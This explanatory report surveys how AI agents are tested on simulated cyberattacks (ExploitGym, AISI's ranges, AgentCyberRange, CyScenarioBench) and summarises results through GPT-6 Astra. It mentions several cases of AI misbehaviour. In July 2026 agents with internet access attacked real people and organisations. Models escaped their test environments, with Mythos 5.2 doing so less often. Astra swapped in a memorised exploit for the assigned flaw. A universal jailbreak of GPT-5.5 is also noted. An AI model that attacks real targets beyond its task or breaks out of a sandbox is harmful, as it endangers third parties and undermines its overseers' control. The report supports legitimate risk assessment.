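# Evaluating AI agents with tools in realistic environments: cyber results, reporting, verification and oversight

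## What is tested, by whom, and in what kind of environment

Evaluating an AI agent means giving an AI model tools, placing it in a computer environment, setting it a task and recording how far it gets. An agent is a model that runs in a loop in which it chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model chooses again. Unlike a chatbot, an agent has tools that let it run commands, write files, browse the web or reach other machines on a network. The tests covered here are mostly simulated cyberattacks. The agent tries to break into computers that the evaluators have set up for the purpose. These tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do when someone asks it to try, rather than what it tends to do unasked.

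These testing methods are new. In 2023, evaluators mostly asked models questions and graded the answers, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk by Mahmoud Ghanem of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI, a government body that has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, moved on to small security puzzles and then to simulated networks of many machines.

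### One run from start to finish

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) ask agents to turn a known flaw in a real program into a working attack, a narrow task that shows all the parts of a run. The agent starts with a prompt that briefly describes the environment and the goal, along with the program's source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default, the researchers withhold the patch because it would reveal the cause of the flaw. The program under attack runs separately, on a target that holds the flag, a freshly generated string that the agent has no permission to read.

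The agent then works in a loop, in which it reads code, writes a script, sends something to the target, looks at the response and revises. If it leaves the target in a bad state, it can request a clean copy. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, an average run lasted about 70 minutes and took about 375 calls to the model. The software that manages those calls, the scaffold, differs between models (Claude Code for Anthropic's, Codex CLI for OpenAI's), so each score measures the model and scaffold together.

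The run can end when the agent submits the flag, gives up, refuses on safety grounds, or reaches the two-hour limit. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up after concluding that the flaw was not exploitable. In a table of results, every outcome except a submitted flag looks like the same failure, although only some of these failures reflect a lack of skill.

Scoring starts with a string comparison to check whether the agent has the flag. In ExploitGym, a separate AI agent, the judge, also reads the record of the run and decides whether the attack used the supplied flaw or got in by an easier route. When two of the authors labelled 58 of these records by hand, one judge agreed with them on all 58 and another on 56.

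The transcript of a run records the agent's actions, the tool outputs and, where available, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it acts. This reasoning may not reflect everything that drives the action. Transcripts are the main evidence of how an agent reached its result, but there are far too many for people to read. When AISI had to re-examine 122 runs in the summer of 2026, its staff combined automated scanning with expert reading, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In a much larger review, Anthropic used an initial scan to select 9.2 million transcripts and had its model Claude read them.

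Evaluators limit runs in different units, so running out of budget means something different from one test to the next. ExploitGym limits time, and other evaluators limit the number of actions. AISI limits tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and allows up to 100 million of them for one attempt at a simulated network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that an attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 at advertised prices with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

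### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models and publish the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lists five cyber evaluations (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym) and range testing by AISI. Much of what a developer reports relies on other people's work. Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, and CyScenarioBench comes from Irregular, a contractor that builds evaluations. AISI also buys outside expertise. The security company SpecterOps helped design and build its simulated networks, as AISI acknowledges on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

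AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its agreements with developers let it test models before release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had not seen, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. METR, an independent non-profit, is known for estimating the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. It also tests models for developers. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites METR's external testing to support its own risk assessment.

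Evaluations often involve both outside researchers and the companies whose models are tested. Academics designed ExploitGym, but employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among its co-authors, and the companies supplied access to their models. Anthropic ran the experiments with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, the model that did best. One AI judge assessed those runs, while two assessed the others, with human reviewers settling disagreements. The benchmark results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were therefore checked in slightly different ways.

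### Why evaluators switch the safeguards off

Released models have misuse filters, which block requests that look like an attack. If the filters stay on, the test mostly measures the filters. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with and without them. With OpenAI's default filters on, 88.2% of runs ended before the agent used any tools, and in the rest it only explored its environment.

Evaluators arrange special access to models. ExploitGym used trusted-access programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and CAISI often receives models with reduced or removed safeguards. Anthropic says it is standard to run cyber evaluations without the safeguards used at release.

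A government that wants to prepare needs to know how capable a model is without its safeguards, because safeguards can fail or be removed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak when they examined GPT-5.5's safeguards. The jailbreak produced prohibited answers to every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied. Users can often remove the safeguards entirely from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

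Special access removes the filters, but a model may still refuse tasks because of its training. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 still refused 36 times and GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, 23 times. Evaluators treat such refusals differently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their recorded failures may be refusals, which would lower a model's score. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, excluded 12 refused runs by Claude Opus 4.7 from their success rates.

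Evaluators also try to get the model's best performance. They explicitly tell it to attack and supply tools, a large budget and usually several attempts. AISI went further and gave agents open internet access, so they could download what they needed as a human attacker would. In July 2026 some agents used that access against real people and organisations, and AISI has since tightened its controls.

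A score from such a test overstates what an ordinary customer could get out of the released product, but it may still understate what the model can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a simple scaffold and a low token cap lower the success rates on its shorter tasks. ExploitGym gives each agent one attempt per task and no specialised tools for analysing flaws.

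### Single tasks

The most basic test is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, a format borrowed from competitions between human hackers. The player connects to a vulnerable server and must find a hidden string. AISI's suite had 95 such tasks in spring 2026 and 96 by July. They cover reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), attacking websites, cryptography, and finding and exploiting flaws.

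AISI sorts the tasks into four tiers by the experience a person would need to complete them. For comparisons over time, it uses a subset of 70 tasks. Of these, 18 suit a technical non-expert (such as a data analyst), 25 an apprentice with one to three years in security, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight an expert with more than ten. Because the expert tier has only eight tasks, each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points of that tier's score.

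Difficulty is also measured by how long a task would take a human expert. The longest would take about 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Most of these times are expert estimates, though AISI timed people on over a third of the suite.

CTFs are easy to repeat and grade, and they test skills separately, so the results can show, for example, that a model fails every cryptography task but passes the web ones. Ghanem noted that most CTFs run only on Linux servers, that any network is flat, meaning every machine can reach every other, and that false leads and monitoring are rare. CTFs are meant to entertain, so they also leave out the dull reconnaissance that makes up much of a real intrusion, which is where Ghanem suspected the bottlenecks for AI models lay. Competitors post solutions to public CTFs online, where a model may have learned them, but public CTFs also provide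 free data on how long humans take.

By mid-2026 the strongest models had nearly reached the limit of what this format could measure. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He said the tests measure "the most bare bones fundamentals". Slater, as a vendor, has a commercial interest in this claim, but AISI reached the same limit with its own longest tasks.

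Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to carry them out in sequence. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. For an agent working alone, at least, the finding seems to show that these tests overestimate it, because an agent that can do each task but cannot combine them is less dangerous than its score suggests.

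### From a known flaw to a working attack

Exploitation benchmarks use real software instead of invented puzzles. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, each built on a flaw that once existed in a widely used program. Ordinary applications and libraries from 161 projects account for 520 tasks, V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) for 185, and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for 193. The agent succeeds if it runs code with privileges it should not have, which is one of the most severe outcomes in computer security.

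Standard defences can be on or off in each task. The researchers ran the whole benchmark with them off, then repeated only the successful tasks with them on. The headline figures therefore apply to software without some of its usual protection, and the second round shows how much that protection helps. The second round leaves out any task where an agent failed with the defences off but might have found another way in with them on.

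The benchmark has no reference solutions for most tasks, because writing a working attack is hard even for specialists. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, and models exploited 239 of them across all the experiments combined. The share of the 898 that a model exploits is therefore a poor measure of how close it came to the maximum. The benchmark also doesn't cover Windows, iOS or Android, and it gives no credit for partial progress.

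ExploitBench is smaller and does give partial credit. It has 41 recent flaws, all in V8, and records how far the agent got with each, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code. CAISI and AISI used it to test Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in their joint study, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Both benchmarks give the agent the flaw and a single program to attack, so they can't show whether it would have found the flaw unaided or what it would do after getting in.

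### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which an agent can attempt a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the institute built its first ranges because even expert-level CTFs test skills in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines.

Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", represents a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets, which the agent has to cross one after another. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network and has to extract data from a protected internal database. The intended route has 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones and describes the original set-up, in which the agent runs in a simple reason-and-act loop in a virtualised environment, with the tools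 of Kali Linux (a Linux distribution for security testing) and some extra software. A run can exceed the model's context window, so the scaffold summarises earlier steps as it goes.

Published estimates of how long the attack would take a human expert differ. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which introduced both of AISI's original ranges, estimated 14 hours, while later AISI and NIST publications give roughly 20. It is safer to compare step counts than to convert them into expert hours.

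The other range in that study, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs physical equipment. An early version of Mythos Preview failed to finish the range because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure provided almost no evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A later version completed the range.

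CTFs usually run in containers, which are lightweight software packages, but building these networks takes more than linking a few containers. Ghanem's team nested full virtual machines on dedicated servers, which let it use several operating systems and put firewalls between sections of the network. The team also wanted the contents of the machines to form a coherent story, so that a document on one machine might reveal how another part of the network is laid out. Software that assembles ranges automatically tends to lose this coherence.

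Unlike a CTF, a range tests whether an agent can carry information from one machine to the next, back out of a dead end and keep going for hundreds of actions. When an agent stalls, the cause isn't clear from the number of steps it completed. AISI notes that the agent may lack the technique for the step where it stalled, or may have lost the ability to plan over such a long run. Telling which requires reading the transcript. AISI also treats its range results as weaker evidence than results from its larger CTF suite, because it has few ranges. These ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

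AgentCyberRange, from Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai, has more networks, and they are public. Its eight ranges contain 156 machines. Only 43 lie on an attack route and the other 113 are decoys, so an agent has to decide where to focus its effort. A separate set of 15 real web applications, with 110 flaws, tests whether an agent can break in from outside, which "The Last Ones" assumes has already happened. Of those flaws, 56 were publicly known, 18 were not, and the researchers planted the other 36.

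The agent can receive one of three levels of help. On the ranges, the lowest level gives it only an entry address, the next gives it a map of the network, and the highest gives it specific weaknesses. Comparing the levels helps show whether agents fail at finding a target or at attacking it. Each run on a range is limited to 500 actions or two hours, and the software logs why the run ended, so that an agent giving up is not confused with a server failure. A checking program looks for markers on each machine and distinguishes ordinary access from full administrator control.

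Some of the ranges include active defences, such as antivirus software, decoy services that record intruders, or another AI agent that plays the defender and reacts to noisy behaviour. These make the tests more realistic, though a simulated defender's value depends on how well it is designed. Publishing the test material lets other teams repeat the work, but the material may end up in the training data of later models.

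Irregular keeps CyScenarioBench private for that reason. Its staff study real incidents, identify the decisions the attackers faced and build new environments around them, with simulated employees who may fall for a deception. The tests run at three levels: a single task, one path through an attack, and a full campaign with several possible paths. Irregular admits that no simulation fully reproduces the complexity and human behaviour of a working organisation. Outsiders cannot see the scenarios, so they have to rely on Irregular's own account of how realistic they are.

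### A search on a real system

In the most realistic environments, nobody has planted security flaws for the models to find. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes two weeks in which AISI engineers set several models to look for security mistakes in the institute's own research platform. They worked on a staging copy, a separate deployment with the same design but no real data or users. The assumed attacker had the command-line access of an ordinary researcher and wanted other people's data or credentials.

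The team tried three methods: a commercial coding agent reviewed the source code, an autonomous agent probed the running system, and a security researcher steered a model by hand, approving each action before it ran. The code review was the easiest to start and produced the most reports marked "high" or "critical", but it also produced the most noise and took the most human time. Experienced engineers found that many of the supposed flaws were minor, impossible to exploit or deliberate design choices.

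Both of the other methods found the same serious mistake, which let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data through a chain of five steps. AISI has since fixed it. One model found the chain for under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

This test provides better evidence than any cyber range does that models can find weaknesses nobody planted, but it is much worse for comparing models. Nobody knows how many flaws the platform contained, so a success rate can't be calculated. People also had to check the findings, because there were no flags to confirm them automatically. Once the engineers had repaired the flaws, the same test could not be run again on a newer model.

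Unlike AISI's ranges, the staging copy had the same detection systems as the working platform. A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, but a more advanced monitor detected some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected network traffic.

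## What published cyber evaluations have found

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated Critical for cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which abilities call for stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. AISI reports that in spring 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Most of what the public knows about the progress in between comes from AISI, which kept running the same tests as the models improved.

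### From two steps to a complete attack

The longest series of comparable scores comes from "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network with a 32-step attack route. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Models completed up to 59% more steps when the limit was raised to 100 million tokens, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau.

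The best single run in that study completed 22 steps, more than two thirds of the route. The researchers estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole route. The remaining steps take people much longer, so a step count overstates the progress of an agent that stalls partway. On "Cooling Tower", the seven-step industrial range, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps and never got past the third.

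Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish "The Last Ones". AISI gave it ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed all 32 steps in three of them and averaged 22, matching the best single run from a few months before. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 on the same budget. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once given access. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence on the model for the research group Epoch AI. He found a real jump in its ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

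AISI then received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. In May AISI reported that this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", the industrial range, in 3 of 10. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. Anthropic had not changed the model's name, so results for "Mythos Preview" can come from either version.

GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range "The Last Ones". AISI first reported 2 completions in 10 attempts, as Digital Watch noted, and AISI's May update gave 3 in 10 without explaining the change. With so few attempts, one extra success means very little. Even the gap between three and six successes is weak evidence of a difference, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 7% to 65% for three in ten and 26% to 88% for six. These results show that models can now finish the range, but not which model does so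 more reliably.

### Expert-level puzzles, and two figures for one model

Results on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks show the same rise over a shorter period. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at such tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens for each.

When AISI published its evaluation of GPT-5.5 a few weeks later, the figure for Mythos Preview was 68.6%. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. The Decoder noted that the gap between the top two models was within the margin of error.

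The published figures only partly explain why Mythos Preview has two scores, 73% and 68.6%. The newer checkpoint is an unlikely cause, because AISI first reported its results in May and it performed better than the old one. Chance is more plausible. All four percentages in the GPT-5.5 evaluation correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 105, which would fit five attempts at each of 21 tasks. If AISI used the same tasks in April, the two scores would be 77 and 72 successes, a difference that could easily arise from repeating the test. AISI may also have changed some of the tasks between the two reports. In either case, the lower score is not evidence that the model got worse.

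### How fast the length of solvable tasks is growing

The percentage of tasks solved is hard to compare between suites, and it stops being useful when models solve nearly everything. AISI therefore also estimates a time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human expert for a model to still complete it with a given probability. AISI mainly uses a probability of 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI expected it to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite and the model gets 2.5 million tokens for each.

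To get this number, AISI runs the model on the whole suite and estimates how success varies with task length. It repeats this for the best model at each date and fits an exponential curve to the resulting horizons. The curve's doubling time summarizes its growth rate. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or nearly sixfold growth a year. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, so it doesn't depend on a single unusual result.

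METR measures time horizons for software engineering, a broader skill that overlaps with hacking. AISI used METR's results to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The two organisations use different tasks and slightly different selections of models, so the similarity of their results makes it less likely that the trend is specific to AISI's test suite. However, both sets of results depend on comparing models with human working times.

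Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond AISI's February trend, but it is unclear by how much because they nearly exhausted the suite. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. Without harder tasks, the suite can provide only a lower bound on the models' horizons. AISI doesn't know whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

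Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Mythos Preview solved all of the longest tasks with 2.5 million tokens, yet in April it failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-level tasks with up to 50 million. At least some of the tasks it failed would probably take a specialist less than eight hours.

### Unreliable runs and failures late in an attack

The same generation of models looks less capable on AgentCyberRange, the public test from Fudan University. Liu and colleagues tested six systems, each a model with its own scaffold, three times each. They capped runs at 150 actions on the web applications and 500 on the networks. GPT-5.5 with Codex came first in both parts. Given only an address, it found and exploited 16.1% of the flaws in the web applications and completed 31.7% of the tasks on the internal networks, on average. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 14.5% and 15.0%,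 and Kimi 2.6, the weakest system, scored 3.0% and 5.7%.

Results varied considerably between runs. GPT-5.5 found 31 different flaws in the web applications across its three runs, but found only 17 of them more than once. On one network, it attacked a vulnerable service with a standard toolkit and failed, but in another run it wrote its own attack and got in. The model's scores rise to 28.2% and 43.9% if a task counts as solved when any of the three runs solved it, which is a relevant measure for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

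On the web applications, agents mostly failed because they never reached the flaw. GPT-5.5's detection rate was 35% for flaws two interactions from the entry page and 11% for flaws six interactions away. Telling the agents which pages were vulnerable raised success by up to 21.8 percentage points.

On the networks, help made less difference. Even when the researchers named specific weaknesses, GPT-5.5 completed only 46.3% of the tasks. Agents spent much of their effort on machines with nothing to exploit, and they often abandoned attacks that had started well. In one case they took control of a company's internal wiki but did not search it systematically for the passwords that would have given them further access. In another, GPT-5.5 got through several network segments but failed to obtain the last credentials it needed. PentestGPT-V2, a specialised penetration-testing agent, failed on the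 same cases as the general agents, so a better scaffold alone may not fix the problem.

Liu and colleagues also saw agents recover after antivirus software removed their files. The same agents repeatedly set off decoy services and left warnings in the logs. These scores are consistent with AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 can finish "The Last Ones", because Liu and colleagues' networks contain decoys, some have defences, and the limit on actions is tight.

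### Open-weight models and Kimi K3

The strongest models so far have been closed, so their developers can restrict who uses them. This is not possible with open-weight models, so defenders have time to prepare only until those models catch up.

In July 2026 AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months. It paired each open model with the closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. On short tasks, with five attempts each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 from June 2026 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On "The Last Ones", over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6's progress until step 11 and then stalled.

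AISI's earlier internal tests, on open models released between January and September 2025, found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The open models also cost less to run. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The closed models in these comparisons date from November 2025 to February 2026, before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. As AISI notes, the estimate therefore doesn't imply that open models will match those two within seven months.

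AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July, shortly before the planned release of its weights. NIST reports that K3 finished the cyber range "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the leading American models averaged step 28.5. Four closed models had finished the range by then, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

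K3's average is close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier, a gap within the 4-to-7-month range. Its one complete run came only three months after Mythos Preview's first. The gap was much wider in exploit development. In ExploitBench, K3 never ran arbitrary code on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so on 20 on average. K3's overall score, which includes credit for partial progress, was 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2.

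The two institutes also placed K3 on a general scale of cyber ability. Their method was inspired by item response theory, a statistical technique that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Each 400-point increase on the scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solves half of a set of tasks would solve about 91% of them with 400 more points. K3's position is less certain than that of other models because it is based on ExploitBench alone. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

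### From Claude Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra

Closed models also show a gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and SecurityWeek reported that it found vulnerabilities nearly as often as Mythos 5, then the company's most capable model, but was far worse at turning them into working attacks. Anthropic said this was deliberate, as it had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. The onyxdigital blog post *It was in the system card* gives average solve rates on nine of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios: 24.4% for Opus 4.8, 33.7% for Opus 5 and 47.0% for Mythos 5. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, it equalled or beat Mythos 5 across the internal cyber tests and substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of them.

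GPT-6 Astra came out the same week, with OpenAI's most detailed set of scores for the Critical rating. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort. This can't be compared directly with the 20 of 41 flaws in the Kimi K3 study, because that figure is an average per attempt, while OpenAI gave full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts led to running arbitrary code.

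OpenAI suspects that the perfect score is too high, because Astra may have learned about old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that ExploitBench covers. These became public between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ends. Astra ran arbitrary code far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found two unreported flaws and built them into its attacks. These results are better evidence of skill than the perfect score, because the model could not have memorised the answers.

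Two other tests avoid known flaws almost entirely. In SRE-Bench, models must work out what 262 compiled programs do without seeing the source code. Its developers wrote the 19 underlying programs privately. With four attempts at each, Astra fully solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%. In Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges from OpenAI, the model attacks software similar to components of the company's internal systems. Astra solved 10 challenges and Sol solved one. All but one of the flaws were zero-days, which the software's makers did not yet know about.

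For the Critical rating, OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack widely used, hardened software in a laboratory. They supervised for safety and checked the results but gave no ideas or directions. The model could search the web and use up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the build lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of an operating system in less than 12 hours.

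Irregular tested the model separately and also found a large improvement, though its results showed the model's limits more clearly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, which use current software and hardware with no planted flaws, while Sol solved 34. On CyScenarioBench, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol, and Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Neither model solved any of FrontierCyber's seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

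That last finding is in tension with OpenAI's rating. One of the two conditions that qualify a model as Critical is the ability to develop working zero-day attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The published laboratory successes cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI and Irregular may also mean different things by "hardened", and OpenAI's runs were long and used many assistants, while Irregular's account doesn't give a token budget or the number of attempts per challenge. It seems fair to conclude that Astra can break some very well-protected software given enough time, but the claim that it can break many such systems depends more on OpenAI's judgement.

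Irregular's difficulty labels also call for caution, because Irregular assigned them by prediction and they evidently don't match what models find difficult. Astra solved 63% of the challenges marked Easy, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, while Sol solved 14% of the Easy ones and 17% of the Hard ones. In a separate set of short tasks, success at evading detection has not improved, at 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol, while Astra scored 100% at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws.

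The main results stand side by side below. "Complete" means that the agent finished every step.

| Model | Test | Runs and budget | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | The Last Ones | 10 runs, 10M tokens | 1.7 of 32 steps on average | AISI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | The Last Ones | 10 runs, 10M tokens | 9.8 steps on average | AISI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 10 runs, 100M tokens | 16 steps on average | AISI |
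| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones | 10 runs, 100M tokens | 22 steps on average, 3 runs complete | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (May 2026) | The Last Ones | 10 runs, 100M tokens | 6 runs complete | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 10 runs, 100M tokens | 3 runs complete | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | The Last Ones | 10 runs, 100M tokens | 3 runs complete (first reported as 2) | AISI |
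| GPT-5.5 with Codex | AgentCyberRange, networks | 3 runs, 500 actions | 31.7% of tasks on average | Liu and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | The Last Ones | 10 runs, 100M tokens | 17 steps on average, 1 run complete | NIST |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | ExploitBench | Best of 5 attempts | 100%, possibly inflated | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierCyber | Not stated | 86 of 226 challenges | Irregular |
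| GPT-6 Astra | CyScenarioBench | Not stated | 59% average success | Irregular |

### The most recent releases

OpenAI's newest model is now GPT-6.2 Astra, so the September scores are for an older one. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, together with Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards. Organisations doing security work can apply for access to the Mythos version (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's main cyber findings, as reported by Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, are that the model is better than its predecessor at discovering vulnerabilities and that, in controlled tests, it was less likely to break out of its test environment.

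METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release, but tested its ability to do AI research, not its cyber capabilities. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. Progress on such tasks has tended to accompany progress in hacking, as the similar doubling times suggest, but it doesn't measure hacking ability directly. AISI's published results on "The Last Ones" end with Kimi K3, and the posts listed on AISI's blog up to late October included no cyber capability score for a newer model.

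## How compute, repeated attempts and model version change a result

In AISI's published results, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on "The Last Ones" with up to 10 million tokens per attempt and 16 steps with up to 100 million. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) expresses the expected success rate as A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B), where M is the model, π the protocol (such as the number of attempts), D the set of tasks, I the information the agent receives, E the environment, H the harness (or scaffold) and B the budget. A published score estimates A for one combination of these, so the same model can score differently if any of the others changes.

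### Steps gained per doubling

In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the average number of completed steps rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the tokens spent. Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same number of steps:

steps at budget B ≈ steps at budget B₀ + s × log₂(B / B₀)

The variable s is the number of steps gained per doubling. The largest gain in the study between 10 and 100 million tokens was 59%. If that gain belongs to Opus 4.6, its average rose from 9.8 steps to 9.8 × 1.59 ≈ 15.6, which fits the rounded figure of 16 that AISI published in April 2026. A tenfold increase is about 3.32 doublings, so a gain of 5.8 steps gives s = 5.8 / 3.32, or about 1.75 steps per doubling. An operator can get this improvement by spending more money, without any special skill.

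If the line continued, Opus 4.6 would need another 9.4 doublings of its token budget to reach step 32. One attempt would then use about 67 billion tokens and cost about $57,000 at the advertised price of $85 per 100 million. This figure is useless as a forecast because the steps are not equally hard, and the later ones take people much longer. An agent that lacks the technique for one step may gain nothing from more tokens. The curve also has to flatten eventually, because the range has only 32 steps.

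Some evidence suggests that performance is already flattening for some models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers measured how fast each model was still improving over the last doubling of tokens before the token limit. They called a curve flat if it rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. For comparison, Opus 4.6's gain of 5.8 steps out of 32 is about 18 points. Three of the five models they examined on "The Last Ones" were still improving at 100 million tokens, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview were not. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the range. With only five runs per model, it is uncertain where each curve flattens, but the earlier study's finding of "no plateau" doesn't hold for every model.

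### Larger budgets on shorter tasks

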